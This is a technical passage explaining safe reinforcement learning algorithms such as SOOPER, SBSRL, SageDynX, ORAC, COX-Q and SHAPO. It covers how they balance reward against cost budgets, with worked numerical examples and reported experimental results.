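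SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL) has no separate phase for widening the safe set. It starts from a *prior policy* $\hat\pi$, which comes from a simulator or recorded data and is safe but earns little reward. In each episode, the agent follows a second policy for as long as it can still safely switch to the prior policy. The algorithm trains this second policy on the task reward plus a bonus for uncertainty.

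### When to hand over

SOOPER discounts the future, so a cost at step $t$ counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as a cost at the start, and the budget $d$ applies to the expected discounted total. Before each step, the ambitious policy proposes an action $a_t$, and the agent computes

$$\Phi_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \gamma^\tau c_\tau \;+\; \gamma^t\, Q_n(s_t, a_t).$$

The sum is the cost so far in this episode. $Q_n$ is a pessimistic estimate of what it would cost to take the proposed action once and then follow the prior policy for good:

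$$Q_n(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \big(c_{t+k} + \lambda_p \lVert \sigma_n(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) \rVert\big)\Big].$$

The expectation uses the model's mean prediction, and the uncertainty term makes up for errors in that prediction. If $\Phi_t$ is below $d$, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

The rule is safe because it always checks one step ahead. If an action passes, the agent can take it, hand over to the prior policy at the next step and still expect a total cost below $d$. So if the next action fails, the agent can hand over then and still expect to stay within budget. If the first action fails, the agent can hand over immediately, because the prior policy alone stays within budget.

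In an invented rollout with a budget of 3 and a discount of 0.9, a race car heads for a goal behind some tyres. Touching a tyre incurs a cost of 1.

| Step | Cost so far | $Q_n$ | $\gamma^t Q_n$ | $\Phi_t$ | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.20 | Goes ahead |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.35 | Goes ahead and brushes a tyre |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 1.71 | Goes ahead |
| 3 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.19 | 3.09 | Hands over |

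At step 3, the ambitious policy would cut between two tyres. That could take the total over 3, so the prior policy takes over and drives around them. If the prior policy's pessimistic cost from there is 1.1, the episode's expected total is at most $0.9 + 0.729 \times 1.1 = 1.70$.

Suppose 1.2 of the 3.0 at step 3 is the penalty for uncertainty. When additional data halve the penalty to 0.6, $Q_n$ is 2.4 and $\Phi_3$ is 2.65, so the car can go through the gap.

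The ambitious policy doesn't have to be in the safe set, since only its combination with the prior policy has to be safe. The algorithms described earlier combine an unfamiliar policy with a safe one by choosing between them at random or by blending their actions. SOOPER runs the unfamiliar policy first and then switches to the safe one. The car can therefore learn about the approach to the gap in every episode, even while the gap itself is off limits.

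### Training in imagination

The agent trains the ambitious policy inside its world model, where collisions do no harm. It applies the same test there, but a failed test ends the simulated episode. The agent then receives one last reward, the lowest return that the prior policy could earn from that state under any plausible model:

$$\tilde r(s_t,a_t) = \begin{cases} \min_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n} V_r^{\hat\pi}(s_t; f) & \text{if } \Phi_t \ge d, \\ r(s_t,a_t) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

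Here $V_r^{\hat\pi}(s;f)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ when the prior policy is in control and the dynamics are $f$.

Suppose the first three steps of the rollout above earn 1 each, which totals 2.71 after discounting, and the prior policy earns at least 4 from step 3 onwards. The simulated return is then $2.71 + 0.729 \times 4 = 5.63$. A wider line around the tyres that passes every test and earns 6 from the same point would give 7.08, so training moves the policy towards the wider line. If the wider line earned only 3, the total would be 4.90, and the agent would do better to let the prior policy take over.

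The agent never has to weigh reward against cost during training, so a standard algorithm for unconstrained problems is enough. Earlier methods also ended simulated episodes early, but their designers had to choose the final reward by hand. SOOPER's final reward is a lower bound on what the agent would earn after handing over control.

The full objective adds the bonus:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big(\tilde r(s_t,a_t) + (\lambda_{\text{explore}} + \lambda_{\text{expand}})\, \lVert \sigma_n(s_t,a_t) \rVert \Big)\Big].$$

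The first weight covers the model's errors about reward, as in SOMBRL. The second covers the reward the agent loses by handing over unnecessarily. Both weights multiply the same uncertainty, so the agent's behaviour depends only on their sum, and separating them matters only in the proof.

In the earlier example with policies A, B and C, a bonus worth more than 0.2 for B's uncertainty makes up the difference between A's reward of 0.5 and B's 0.3, so the agent runs B. The bonus has to stay above 0.2 until the agent has learned enough about C, so its weight must be large. In the proof, $\lambda_{\text{expand}}$ is proportional to

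$$\frac{\lambda_p\,(2+\lambda_p)^2}{\delta_c},$$

where $\delta_c$ is the slack that the best safe policy leaves in the budget. A small slack requires a large bonus, just as a small gap did for OptPess-LP. With four state variables, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\beta = 2$, noise of 0.1 and costs of at most 1 per step, $\lambda_p$ is about 5,900, and the numerator is about 200 billion. A bonus anywhere near that size would drown out the task reward, so a practical version needs much smaller weights.

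### What the theorems guarantee

Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER is safe and that its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. They make four main assumptions:

- The model is calibrated, and the noise is Gaussian.
- The dynamics, the reward, the cost and the model's uncertainty change smoothly, at rates with known limits.
- The prior policy is within budget under every model that is plausible at the start. In the true environment, its expected future cost is never higher than that of the best safe policy, whatever the state.
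- The best safe policy's expected cost is strictly below the budget, though it may be arbitrarily close.

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every episode has an expected cost within budget, and the regret over $N$ episodes is at most of order

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N},$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much the data could reveal about the dynamics. This bound covers performance throughout learning.

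The large power of $\Gamma$ comes mostly from the expansion bonus. The error bound $\beta$ grows as $\sqrt{\Gamma}$ and the expansion weight grows as $\beta^3$, so the square of that weight, which appears in the regret bound, grows as $\Gamma^3$. Summing the uncertainty over all episodes contributes the remaining $\sqrt{\Gamma}$. For the bound to guarantee that the average regret per episode goes to zero, $\Gamma$ must grow more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. For very smooth dynamics $\Gamma$ grows only as a power of $\log N$, but for rougher ones the bound may be useless.

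The proof splits the regret into two parts. One is the ordinary loss from planning with an imperfect model. The other is the difference between running the best safe policy freely and running it under the handover rule, which may interrupt it unnecessarily.

These interruptions become rarer as more data reduce the pessimism. Under the best safe policy, the cost so far plus the true cost of switching to the prior policy is at least $\delta_c$ below the budget at every step, so the rule can interrupt only if pessimism adds $\delta_c$ or more to the estimate. If $\delta_c$ is 0.2 and pessimism adds 0.1 on average, this happens with a probability of at most one half. Once more data have reduced the average to 0.01, the probability is at most 5%.

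For this to work, the agent's uncertainty must also shrink for actions that the handover rule forbids. The proof gets the necessary data from the prior policy. It assumes that the prior policy draws its actions from a Gaussian distribution, so that it occasionally tries any action at all, and the resulting constant contains the factor

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{D^2}{2 s^2}\Big),$$

where $D$ is the width of the action range and $s$ is the spread of the prior policy's actions. For steering between −1 and 1 with a spread of 0.5, the factor is about 3,000. With a spread of 0.2, it is about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The guarantee is therefore practically empty for a cautious driver who nearly always does the same thing. C-UCRL has a similar weakness, since it relies on a safe baseline that sometimes tries every action.

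The slack condition is also stronger than keeping the average cost below the budget, because the proof requires positive slack after every possible history. In the earlier example with a fast route that costs 5 and a slow one that costs 1, choosing by coin toss costs 3 on average, which is below a budget of 3.5. But SOOPER counts the collisions in the current episode so, ignoring discounting, it would hand over before the fourth collision on the fast route. In tasks where costs vary a lot between episodes, SOOPER may keep interrupting a policy that meets the budget on average.

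If the prior policy has a higher cost than the best safe policy in some states, SOOPER may never be able to reach the best safe policy. According to Wendl and colleagues, it then converges to the best policy from which it can always switch to the prior policy without exceeding the cost budget.

### Shifted dynamics, images and a real car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, walking with a two-legged robot and with a humanoid, reaching goals among obstacles, and driving a race car past obstacles. They trained each prior policy in a simulator whose dynamics differed from those of the task. For example, they varied the length of the cart's pole and the strength of its motor. The race car's simulator left out the forces between the tyres and the ground.

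The comparison included three other ways to improve the same prior policies. SAILR (Wagener et al., 2021) also switches to a backup policy when an action looks dangerous. CRPO and Primal-Dual are standard methods for constrained problems and don't guarantee safety during learning. Each experiment used five random seeds, and a policy's cost was the average over 128 trajectories.

SOOPER's average cost stayed within budget throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it improved on the prior policy at least as much as any other method that stayed within budget.

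In a sixth test, the agent had to swing up the pole using only camera images, three greyscale frames of 64 × 64 pixels at a time. Its world model predicted the output of an image-processing network that Wendl and colleagues had trained in advance along with the prior policy. SOOPER stayed within budget and performed nearly as well as possible.

They also trained a prior policy without a simulator, from 2 million recorded steps of the Safety Gym task PointGoal1. Starting from this policy, SOOPER outperformed all the other methods and stayed within budget. But 2 million steps is a lot of data, equal to 2,000 full episodes, and someone has to collect it safely first.

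The most demanding test used a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car received a new command 60 times per second, with delays in both steering and position measurements. The cost of hitting a tyre was the car's kinetic energy, so faster crashes incurred a higher cost. SOOPER started from a policy trained in a simulator and roughly doubled its reward, while the average cost over five runs stayed within budget throughout. A second version started from a policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps, roughly ten minutes of driving, and achieved similar results. The recordings came from the simulator-trained policy, so this version also depended indirectly on a simulator.

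These averages match the guarantee, which is about expected cost. They don't show that every single run was within budget.

### What each part contributes

The safety comes mainly from the handover rule. When Wendl and colleagues kept the rule but trained the ambitious policy with CRPO, the agent was still safe on all the tasks, but it learned more slowly and ended up with less reward.

Ending simulated episodes at the handover makes the agent less dependent on the prior policy. On the cart-pole and race-car tasks, the number of handovers fell during training. A variant that let simulated episodes continue kept incurring high costs, because it never learned in training that a risky action would trigger a handover in the real environment.

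Much of SOOPER's learning speed comes from starting with the prior policy. In one test, the prior policy had learned to reach goals with a radius of 0.3, and the new goals had a radius of 0.15. An agent that used the prior policy only for handovers, and trained its ambitious policy from scratch, did not learn the task in 200 episodes. Another agent started from the prior policy and used braking as its backup. It stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER, since a stopped robot can't reach the goal.

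In the cart-pole tests of pessimism and optimism mentioned earlier, extra pessimism reduced reward only slightly. The bonus had a single best size. With a smaller bonus, the agent explored too little to expand the safe set, and with a larger one it spent too many episodes exploring. The bonus size mattered less as training went on, because the reward lost to early over-exploration was averaged over more episodes.

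This experiment changed both bonus weights together, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from expansion and how much from ordinary exploration. The cart-pole task is also not a trap like the example with A, B and C.

The theorem's assumption about noise seems to matter little in practice. Wendl and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions between −1 and 1, so the noise was neither Gaussian nor simply added to the next state. SOOPER stayed within budget on all five tasks without a drop in performance, even though the prior policies had been trained without such noise.

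### A minimum of information instead of a bonus

Members of the same research group later criticised the bonus. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that its weight needs careful tuning and that penalties such as SOOPER's make the cost estimate too conservative. Their algorithm, SBSRL, maximises reward alone but requires each policy to gather a minimum amount of information:

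$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi, \mu_n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi, f^m) \le d - \Delta \;\text{ for } m = 1, \dots, M, \qquad J_\sigma(\pi, \mu_n) \ge d_\sigma.$$

$J_\sigma$ is the expected total uncertainty along the policy's trajectories. The agent checks the cost in each of $M$ sampled models $f^m$, with a safety margin $\Delta$ in case none of them matches the true dynamics exactly.

In the example with A, B and C, no uncertainty is left about policy A, so A fails the last requirement and the agent must run B. The requirement works however little reward B earns, whereas a bonus has to outweigh the reward lost by choosing B over A. If the policy with the highest reward is already informative enough, the requirement doesn't change the agent's choice.

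The agent stops exploring when no safe policy meets the requirement. Vignola and colleagues set $d_\sigma = \varepsilon/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the weight that converts uncertainty into the largest possible error in a return. When exploration stops, every safe policy has an uncertainty below $d_\sigma$, so the estimates of its reward and cost are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$.

SBSRL is provably safe throughout learning and finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one it can reach safely. However, the analysis bounds only simple regret, because the agent may have to run poor policies until it stops exploring. SBSRL directs exploration towards information more reliably than SOOPER, but loses the guarantee on performance during learning that SOOPER was designed to provide.

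The safety proof also requires sampling a very large number of models. With four state variables, a norm bound of 3 on the dynamics and an accepted failure probability of 1%, the formula gives more than 300 million, even before it accounts for how closely one of them must match the true dynamics. Vignola and colleagues say far fewer are enough in practice.

In their pendulum experiment, SBSRL found a good policy faster than versions of ACTSAFE that explored for three or five episodes first. The requirement made little difference in the first episode, when the most rewarding policy was informative anyway. $d_\sigma$ also needs tuning, since a higher threshold sometimes led to faster learning. They also tested a neural-network version on a real race car, with three seeds and a prior policy trained on real recordings. This version got more reward than the prior policy and stayed safe, while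 a variant that used the average cost estimate had higher costs during training.

### Exploring without resets

SOOPER and SBSRL both learn in episodes, so someone has to return the car to the start after each attempt. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent, such as a drone in flight, that learns during one continuous run. The agent must satisfy its safety limits at every step, not just on average.

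The agent starts in a known safe set of states, where a given controller can keep it indefinitely. For the drone, these are states in which it is moving slowly. Every plan must obey the limits and lead back to this set under all plausible models, so the agent can always return. But it rarely follows a plan all the way back. After a few steps, it updates its model with the new measurements and plans again from its current state.

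To learn the dynamics, the agent looks for a safe plan that reaches a poorly understood state under at least one plausible model. The drone may not get there, since its model is wrong, but it learns something either way. Suppose that an error in the drone's position can grow by at most 10% per step, and ignore noise. If the model is accurate to 1 centimetre at every step, then after ten steps the drone is at most

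$$0.01 \times (1 + 1.1 + \dots + 1.1^9) \approx 0.16 \text{ metres}$$

from where the plan put it. If it is further away than that, the model was off by more than a centimetre at some point on the way, and the agent has just measured the error. If it is closer, it has come near the state it wanted to learn about.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that this search ends after a finite number of plans. By then the agent knows the dynamics, to within a chosen tolerance, everywhere it can safely go. The noise limits how small the tolerance can be.

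Learning the dynamics everywhere is wasteful if the agent has only one task. Their second algorithm, SageDynX, therefore compares two returns before each new round of exploration:

- the highest return of any policy that is safe under at least one plausible model, judged by the most favourable such model
- the highest guaranteed return of any policy that is safe under all plausible models

If the two are close, the agent stops exploring, because learning more couldn't increase its reward much. In the example, C might be safe and might earn 1, while A is certainly safe and earns 0.5, so the agent keeps exploring and can run B to learn about C. If C turns out to be unsafe, the first number drops to 0.5 and the agent settles for A. SageDynX is optimistic about both safety and reward when it decides whether to keep exploring, but strictly pessimistic about safety when it acts.

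With high probability, SageDynX never breaks the limits and learns a nearly optimal policy, at least over a fixed planning horizon. The assumptions are demanding. The noise must have a known upper limit, and the agent must already know the dynamics accurately inside the safe set and be able to steer between any two states in it. When errors grow from step to step, the bound on learning time grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

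In simulations, Prajapat and colleagues had a drone follow a heart-shaped path and a car follow a racetrack. They measured regret as the distance from the position of an agent that knew the true dynamics. Over ten random seeds, SageDynX had about a tenth as much regret as either an agent that never updated its model or a two-stage agent that explored first and pursued the task afterwards.

The second comparison supports the complaint about separate exploration phases, but the size of the difference depends on how long the first phase lasts. Prajapat and colleagues fixed it at 500 steps for the drone and 1,000 for the car, and a shorter phase might have done better. Their implementation checked each drone plan against only 15 sampled models and left out the extra safety margin that the proof requires for a finite sample, but they observed no violations in the drone experiment.

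## What happens when reward and cost push the policy in opposite directions?

An agent can estimate reward and cost separately, but it has to use both estimates to make a single change to its policy. Under the optimistic-pessimistic rule, a change that increases estimated reward often increases estimated cost too. The estimates may come from different models of the world, and uncertainty raises both, so an unfamiliar action looks both more rewarding and more dangerous.

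### One floor for reward, another for cost

Suppose a delivery robot has a cost budget of 3 and can choose among four policies, but it's uncertain whether the warehouse floor is grippy or slippery. Each cell gives the reward, then the cost.

| Policy | Floor grips | Floor slips |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| Brisk | 10, 1 | 4, 2.8 |
| Fast | 12, 1 | 5, 6 |
| Ramp | 9, 5 | 1, 0 |

The ramp is a shortcut with an open edge. If the floor is slippery, the robot can't climb the ramp, so it gets little reward but can't fall off the edge.

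The optimistic-pessimistic rule picks Brisk, with an estimated reward of 10 and an estimated cost of 2.8. The reward estimate assumes that the floor grips, and the cost estimate assumes that it doesn't. Brisk is still safe, because its cost is at most 2.8 on either floor, which is within budget. If the floor grips, its reward is 10 and its cost is only 1. Any policy in the safe set is likewise within budget under every plausible model, including the one in which its reward is highest.

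An agent that combines the highest plausible reward with the lowest plausible cost, even when they come from different floors, may run a policy for a reward it can't get within budget. Ramp, for example, seems to earn 9 at a cost of 0, but it costs 5 on the only floor where it earns 9. OptCMDP avoids this mistake by taking both estimates from one plausible model. Uncapped bonuses like OptPess-LP's can also make the agent run a policy for a reward it can't get, because they can raise the reward estimate above what is possible in any plausible model.

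An agent that uses one model for both estimates can underestimate the cost. In the model with the highest reward, Fast has a reward of 12 and a cost of 1, so the agent picks it and goes 3 over budget if the floor slips. *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes a formulation that checks the cost in the model with the lowest reward. Ramp passes this check with a cost of 0, because the robot gets the least reward in the model where it can't reach the edge.

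A single model chosen for its reward often predicts a cost below the worst case, so using it for both estimates amounts to optimism about cost. The agent could instead use the model with the highest cost for both, an alternative the 2023 paper mentions. This is safe, but it lowers Brisk's estimated reward to 4, so the robot stays with Steady and never learns that the floor grips.

### When the gradients cancel

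An agent usually improves a neural-network policy in small steps along a gradient, the direction in which an estimate rises fastest. Here $g_r$ is the gradient of the reward estimate and $g_c$ is the gradient of the cost estimate. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a *gradient conflict* as $\langle g_r, g_c\rangle > 0$, meaning that a small step along $g_r$ raises both estimates.

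The optimistic-pessimistic rule adds a conflict of its own. Suppose the agent adds the same margin $\beta\sigma$ to its average reward estimate $\mu_r$ and its average cost estimate $\mu_c$, and weighs cost by a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. It then follows

$$g_r - \lambda g_c = \nabla\mu_r - \lambda\nabla\mu_c + (1-\lambda)\,\beta\,\nabla\sigma.$$

If $\lambda$ is below 1, the agent seeks out uncertainty, and if $\lambda$ is above 1, it avoids it. At exactly 1 the margins cancel, and the agent behaves as if it had no uncertainty estimate. The multiplier is supposed to set the price of cost, but here it also decides whether the agent explores. (With different margins for reward and cost, the switch happens at a different value of $\lambda$.)

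For example, the robot might choose its speed and how far to move sideways onto unfamiliar floor. Each unit of speed raises the reward by 1. Each unit of sideways movement raises $\sigma$ by 1 but changes neither average estimate. With $\beta = 2$, the gradients are $g_r = (1, 2)$ and $g_c = (0, 2)$.

| $\lambda$ | $g_r - \lambda g_c$ | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1, 1) | Speeds up and moves onto the unfamiliar floor |
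| 1 | (1, 0) | Only speeds up |
| 1.5 | (1, −1) | Speeds up and moves back |

Suppose the agent adjusts $\lambda$ as it learns, its pessimistic cost estimate is $2 + 2y$ at sideways position $y$, and the budget is 3. In each update, the robot moves sideways by a quarter of the second gradient component, and then $\lambda$ changes by half the estimate's excess over the budget. Starting from $y = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, the robot swings between about $y = 0$ and $y = 1$ roughly every nine updates, so its cost estimate swings between about 2 and 4. It never settles at $y = 0.5$, where the estimate would equal the budget. This example leaves out new data, which would shrink $\sigma$ and weaken the conflict. LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian helps damp such swings, but the reward and cost margins still pull in opposite directions.

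Cancellation can also leave an agent with a fixed $\lambda$ stuck on a suboptimal policy. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) proves this for agents that are pessimistic about both the objective and the cost, each under its own worst model. In its example, there are two plausible models and the policy always takes action 2. A small shift towards action 1 improves the objective in one model exactly as much as it worsens the cost in the other, so the gradients cancel. Switching completely to action 1 would be better, but following the gradient doesn't lead there. With a discount factor of 0.9, where neither the total objective nor the total cost can exceed 10, the stuck policy's combined score can be at least 1.7 worse than the best one. This can't happen with a single model, because reward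 minus $\lambda$ times cost is then simply another reward function. The theorem doesn't cover optimism about reward, but the optimistic-pessimistic rule also adds gradients from different models, so it may get stuck in a similar way.

Kitamura and colleagues proposed following one gradient at a time. The agent sets a target for the objective, then improves whichever of the objective and the cost is further from its limit. They originally claimed that this always leads to a nearly optimal policy, but an erratum withdraws the claim because the proof relied on a false identity. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, also follow one gradient at a time, but without searching for the target. With a discount factor of 0.9, their method ran about two to four times as fast on four test problems.

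They also give a proof that it finds a good policy quickly. But *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) shows that with several costs, deciding whether any policy meets all the worst-case limits is NP-hard, even when the model set limits each state and action separately, as the error bands in this report do. There is therefore probably no fast method that always works, though methods like this one may work well on particular problems.

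Other researchers keep both gradients and remove the parts that conflict. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this when it updates the policy, using only samples that already appear to meet the safety requirement. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) proves that whenever the gradients conflict, an update can still raise the return and lower the risk together if the gradients are exact, which they aren't for an agent with little data.

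Giving safety priority whenever it conflicts with reward can stop reward from improving. *SB-TRPO* (2025) measured the angle between CPO's policy updates and the reward gradient in tasks where the target was zero cost. The angle was mostly around 90° or more, so most updates left reward roughly unchanged or reduced it.

### ORAC: optimism for exploring, caution for the final policy

The conflict over uncertainty disappears if the agent is optimistic about cost while it explores, because an unfamiliar action then looks better on both reward and cost. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* does this with ORAC (Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic). ORAC trains several reward and cost critics directly on recorded experience, without a world model, and treats their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

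ORAC is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn about one policy from data that another policy collected. It trains a cautious policy for later use and explores with a modified version. At each step, it shifts the cautious policy's average action along the gradient of

$$\hat Q_r^{\text{high}} - \bar\lambda\, \hat Q_c^{\text{low}}, \qquad \bar\lambda = \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \hat Q_c^{\text{low}} - d\big),$$

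where "high" and "low" are the upper and lower confidence bounds. If even the low cost estimate is above the limit $d$, cost gets more weight, and otherwise it gets less.

ORAC is optimistic about epistemic uncertainty but pessimistic about aleatoric uncertainty (luck). It estimates cost by averaging over only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5% of episodes, a measure known as *conditional value at risk* (CVaR).

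In one test, an agent had to cross a maze by a short or a long path. The short path had a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard was there, and the long path always had a cost of 4. The average cost of the worst 5% of episodes could not exceed 5. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short path's average cost was only 4.7, but its average over the worst 5% of episodes was 20, so the long path was the right choice. ORAC's main competitor, WCSAC, has the same cautious cost estimates but no optimistic exploration.

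| Chance of a guard | WCSAC finds the long path | ORAC finds the long path |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% of runs | 100% of runs |
| 10% | 30% of runs | 80% of runs |

In its failed runs, WCSAC took neither path. The paper attributes this to an overestimate of the long path's cost.

The advantage was smaller in other tasks. In Safety-Gymnasium's button task, with a cost limit of 10, ORAC's cost averaged 9.6 over the worst half of episodes and WCSAC's averaged 11.9, but ORAC earned slightly less reward (13.9 against 14.2). These differences are within the variation between runs. In a task that involved controlling a building's energy use despite random power cuts, ORAC's reward was −1,299 and WCSAC's was −1,418, and both met the cost limit.

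More optimism didn't always help. In the button task, the cost over the worst half of episodes rose from 9.6 to 13.5 when the reward margin increased from 4 to 5 standard deviations. It also rose to 14.3 when the cost margin decreased from 1 to 0.5.

ORAC doesn't limit the cost of exploration. According to the paper, ORAC aims for a safe policy at deployment and doesn't guarantee safety during training.

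### COX-Q: changing the exploratory action

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) adds such a limit. Its algorithm, COX-Q, also explores by shifting the average action, but first checks whether the shift would improve both estimates.

COX-Q uses the gradient $g_r$ of the high reward estimate and the gradient $g_c$ of the low cost estimate. If the average cost estimate is within the limit, the agent follows $g_r$ alone. (The paper's pseudocode keeps the cost term here too.) If the estimate is over the limit, the agent starts from $g_r - \lambda g_c$ and looks for the closest direction $g$ that satisfies

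$$\langle g_r, g\rangle \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \langle g_c, g\rangle \le 0,$$

so that reward doesn't fall and cost doesn't rise. The inner products also account for how much the policy's actions vary in each direction, which we can ignore in an example where the variation is equal.

Suppose that more speed now raises the average reward by 3 and the average cost by 2, while moving sideways again only adds uncertainty. With $\beta = 1$, $g_r = (3, 1)$ and $g_c = (2, -1)$. The minus sign comes from optimism: an uncertain action has a lower low cost estimate. If $\lambda = 0.5$, the starting direction is $(2, 1.5)$, which raises the low cost estimate by $2\times 2 - 1.5 = 2.5$. COX-Q removes the part that points along $g_c$:

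$$(2,\, 1.5) - \frac{2.5}{5}\,(2,\, -1) = (1,\, 2).$$

The new direction increases speed half as much and moves further onto the unfamiliar floor. The reward estimate still rises, and the low cost estimate stays the same.

If $\lambda = 2.5$, the starting direction is $(-2, 3.5)$, which lowers the reward estimate by 2.5. COX-Q adds back a quarter of $g_r$ and gets $(-1.25, 3.75)$, so the robot slows down less than it otherwise would.

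### How far to go

Optimism about cost could still lead the agent into danger, so COX-Q sets the length of the step using the average cost estimate. Let $s$ be the rate at which that estimate rises along the chosen direction, and $r$ the amount left before it reaches the limit. The agent takes

- the longest allowed step if $s$ is negative
- a step of at most $r/s$ if $s$ is positive and the estimate is within the limit
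- no step if $s$ is positive and the estimate is already over the limit.

In the example, the direction $(1, 2)$ raises the average cost estimate by 2, because the robot speeds up. The robot is already over the limit, so it doesn't take the step and explores only through the policy's ordinary randomness. The direction $(-1.25, 3.75)$ lowers the average estimate by 2.5, so the robot takes the full step. If the robot were 0.5 below the limit, it would follow $g_r = (3, 1)$, which raises the average estimate by 6 per unit, and stop after a twelfth of a unit.

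COX-Q also adjusts the longest allowed step during training. It compares the average cost of recently collected data with the limit, and is meant to explore further when the average is below the limit and less far otherwise.

COX-Q uses a low estimate of cost to influence where the agent explores, an average estimate to limit how far it explores, and a cautious estimate to train the policy it will eventually use. These estimates don't bound the true cost if the average estimate is wrong. Li and colleagues say the method doesn't control the cost of data collection effectively while the critics are unreliable, especially early in training.

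### Quantile critics

An ordinary critic predicts one number, the expected total. COX-Q's critics predict 25 or 32 *quantiles*, such as the cost that 90% of outcomes stay below. The spread between quantiles shows how much outcomes vary by chance, and disagreement between critics about the same quantile shows epistemic uncertainty. If five critics put the 90% quantile at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. The low estimate, set three standard deviations below the average, is 5.8.

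The quantiles also help correct a bias. A policy that learns to pick actions with low estimated cost and high estimated reward will favour actions whose cost the critics have underestimated or whose reward they have overestimated. In some tasks, COX-Q therefore pools the predictions of all its critics and drops the lowest ones for cost and the highest ones for reward.

### Where the conflict is strong

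Li and colleagues tested COX-Q on three groups of tasks. In one, Safe Velocity, four simulated robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit, so reward and cost conflicted directly. Over ten random seeds, COX-Q learned quickly and its final policies had almost no cost. Its cost during data collection stayed near or below the cost limit, which the paper gives as 5 in one place and 25 in another. Every competing method had higher training costs on at least one robot.

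Ablations on these tasks separate the effects of the algorithm's two halves. The quantile critics accounted for most of the gain in reward. Optimistic exploration raised training costs in both ORAC's form and COX-Q's, but COX-Q's step limits kept its costs within budget.

The second group used SMARTS, a driving simulator, with a cost limit of nearly zero, so the car was over the limit throughout training. This made conflicts frequent. The table compares COX-Q with a version of ORAC that had the same quantile critics, and with CAL, which estimates cost cautiously and doesn't explore optimistically. Each cell gives collisions and off-road events during training, then collisions and time-outs in 2,000 test drives.

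| Scenario | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,544; 186; 1 | 3,215; 97; 887 | 1,665; 99; 0 |
| Intersection | 739; 23; 1 | 3,589; 18; 12 | 1,123; 12; 0 |
| T-junction | 1,675; 36; 17 | 3,837; 28; 86 | 1,794; 21; 5 |

COX-Q had 48% to 69% fewer unsafe events during training than ORAC. In overtaking tests, the two had about the same number of collisions, but ORAC failed to reach the goal in time in 44% of drives. CAL had the fewest unsafe events during training but more collisions afterwards.

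Li and colleagues trained each method only once on SMARTS, so chance may explain the smaller differences. They also didn't test the quantile critics on SMARTS without optimistic exploration. The results suggest that COX-Q explores better than ORAC when reward and cost conflict, but they don't show that a car needs optimistic exploration.

### Where cost is rare

The third group, Safe Navigation, consisted of five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with scattered obstacles. COX-Q's rewards were at least as high as those of the other off-policy methods, and clearly higher on the harder tasks. But its exploration made little difference in the ablations, where the quantile critics did about as well alone as with COX-Q's or ORAC's exploration.

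Reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, and in fewer than 2% on the box-pushing task. When they don't conflict, COX-Q makes no correction and behaves almost like ORAC. Li and colleagues suggest that most gradients are close to zero because the robot rarely hits anything or reaches a goal.

An agent can be unsafe even when the rate of conflict is low. The critics underestimated cost early in training, and the agent exceeded the limit during both training and testing. COX-Q can detect a conflict only if its critics predict some danger, so the rate may be low partly because the critics did not yet predict some collisions. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimated cost, more than exploration, is the main obstacle in these tasks.

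### SHAPO: doubting the policy instead of the world

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) applies pessimism to the policy's parameters, the numbers in its neural network. If a tiny change to these numbers would make the policy much worse, the agent probably has too little data about the situations involved. SHAPO therefore uses this sensitivity as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

Combined with a Lagrangian method, each update has three steps:

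1. Compute the gradient of reward minus $\lambda$ times cost at the current parameters.
2. Move a short distance in the direction that makes this total worse, and compute the gradient again.
3. Return to the original parameters and update them with the new gradient.

SHAPO evaluates reward and cost under the same pessimistic parameters. However, the pessimism applies to their combined total, and the worst parameter change for that total may not be the worst for cost alone. SHAPO also leaves the choice of $\lambda$ to the algorithm it modifies, so it doesn't remove the conflict between the reward and cost gradients.

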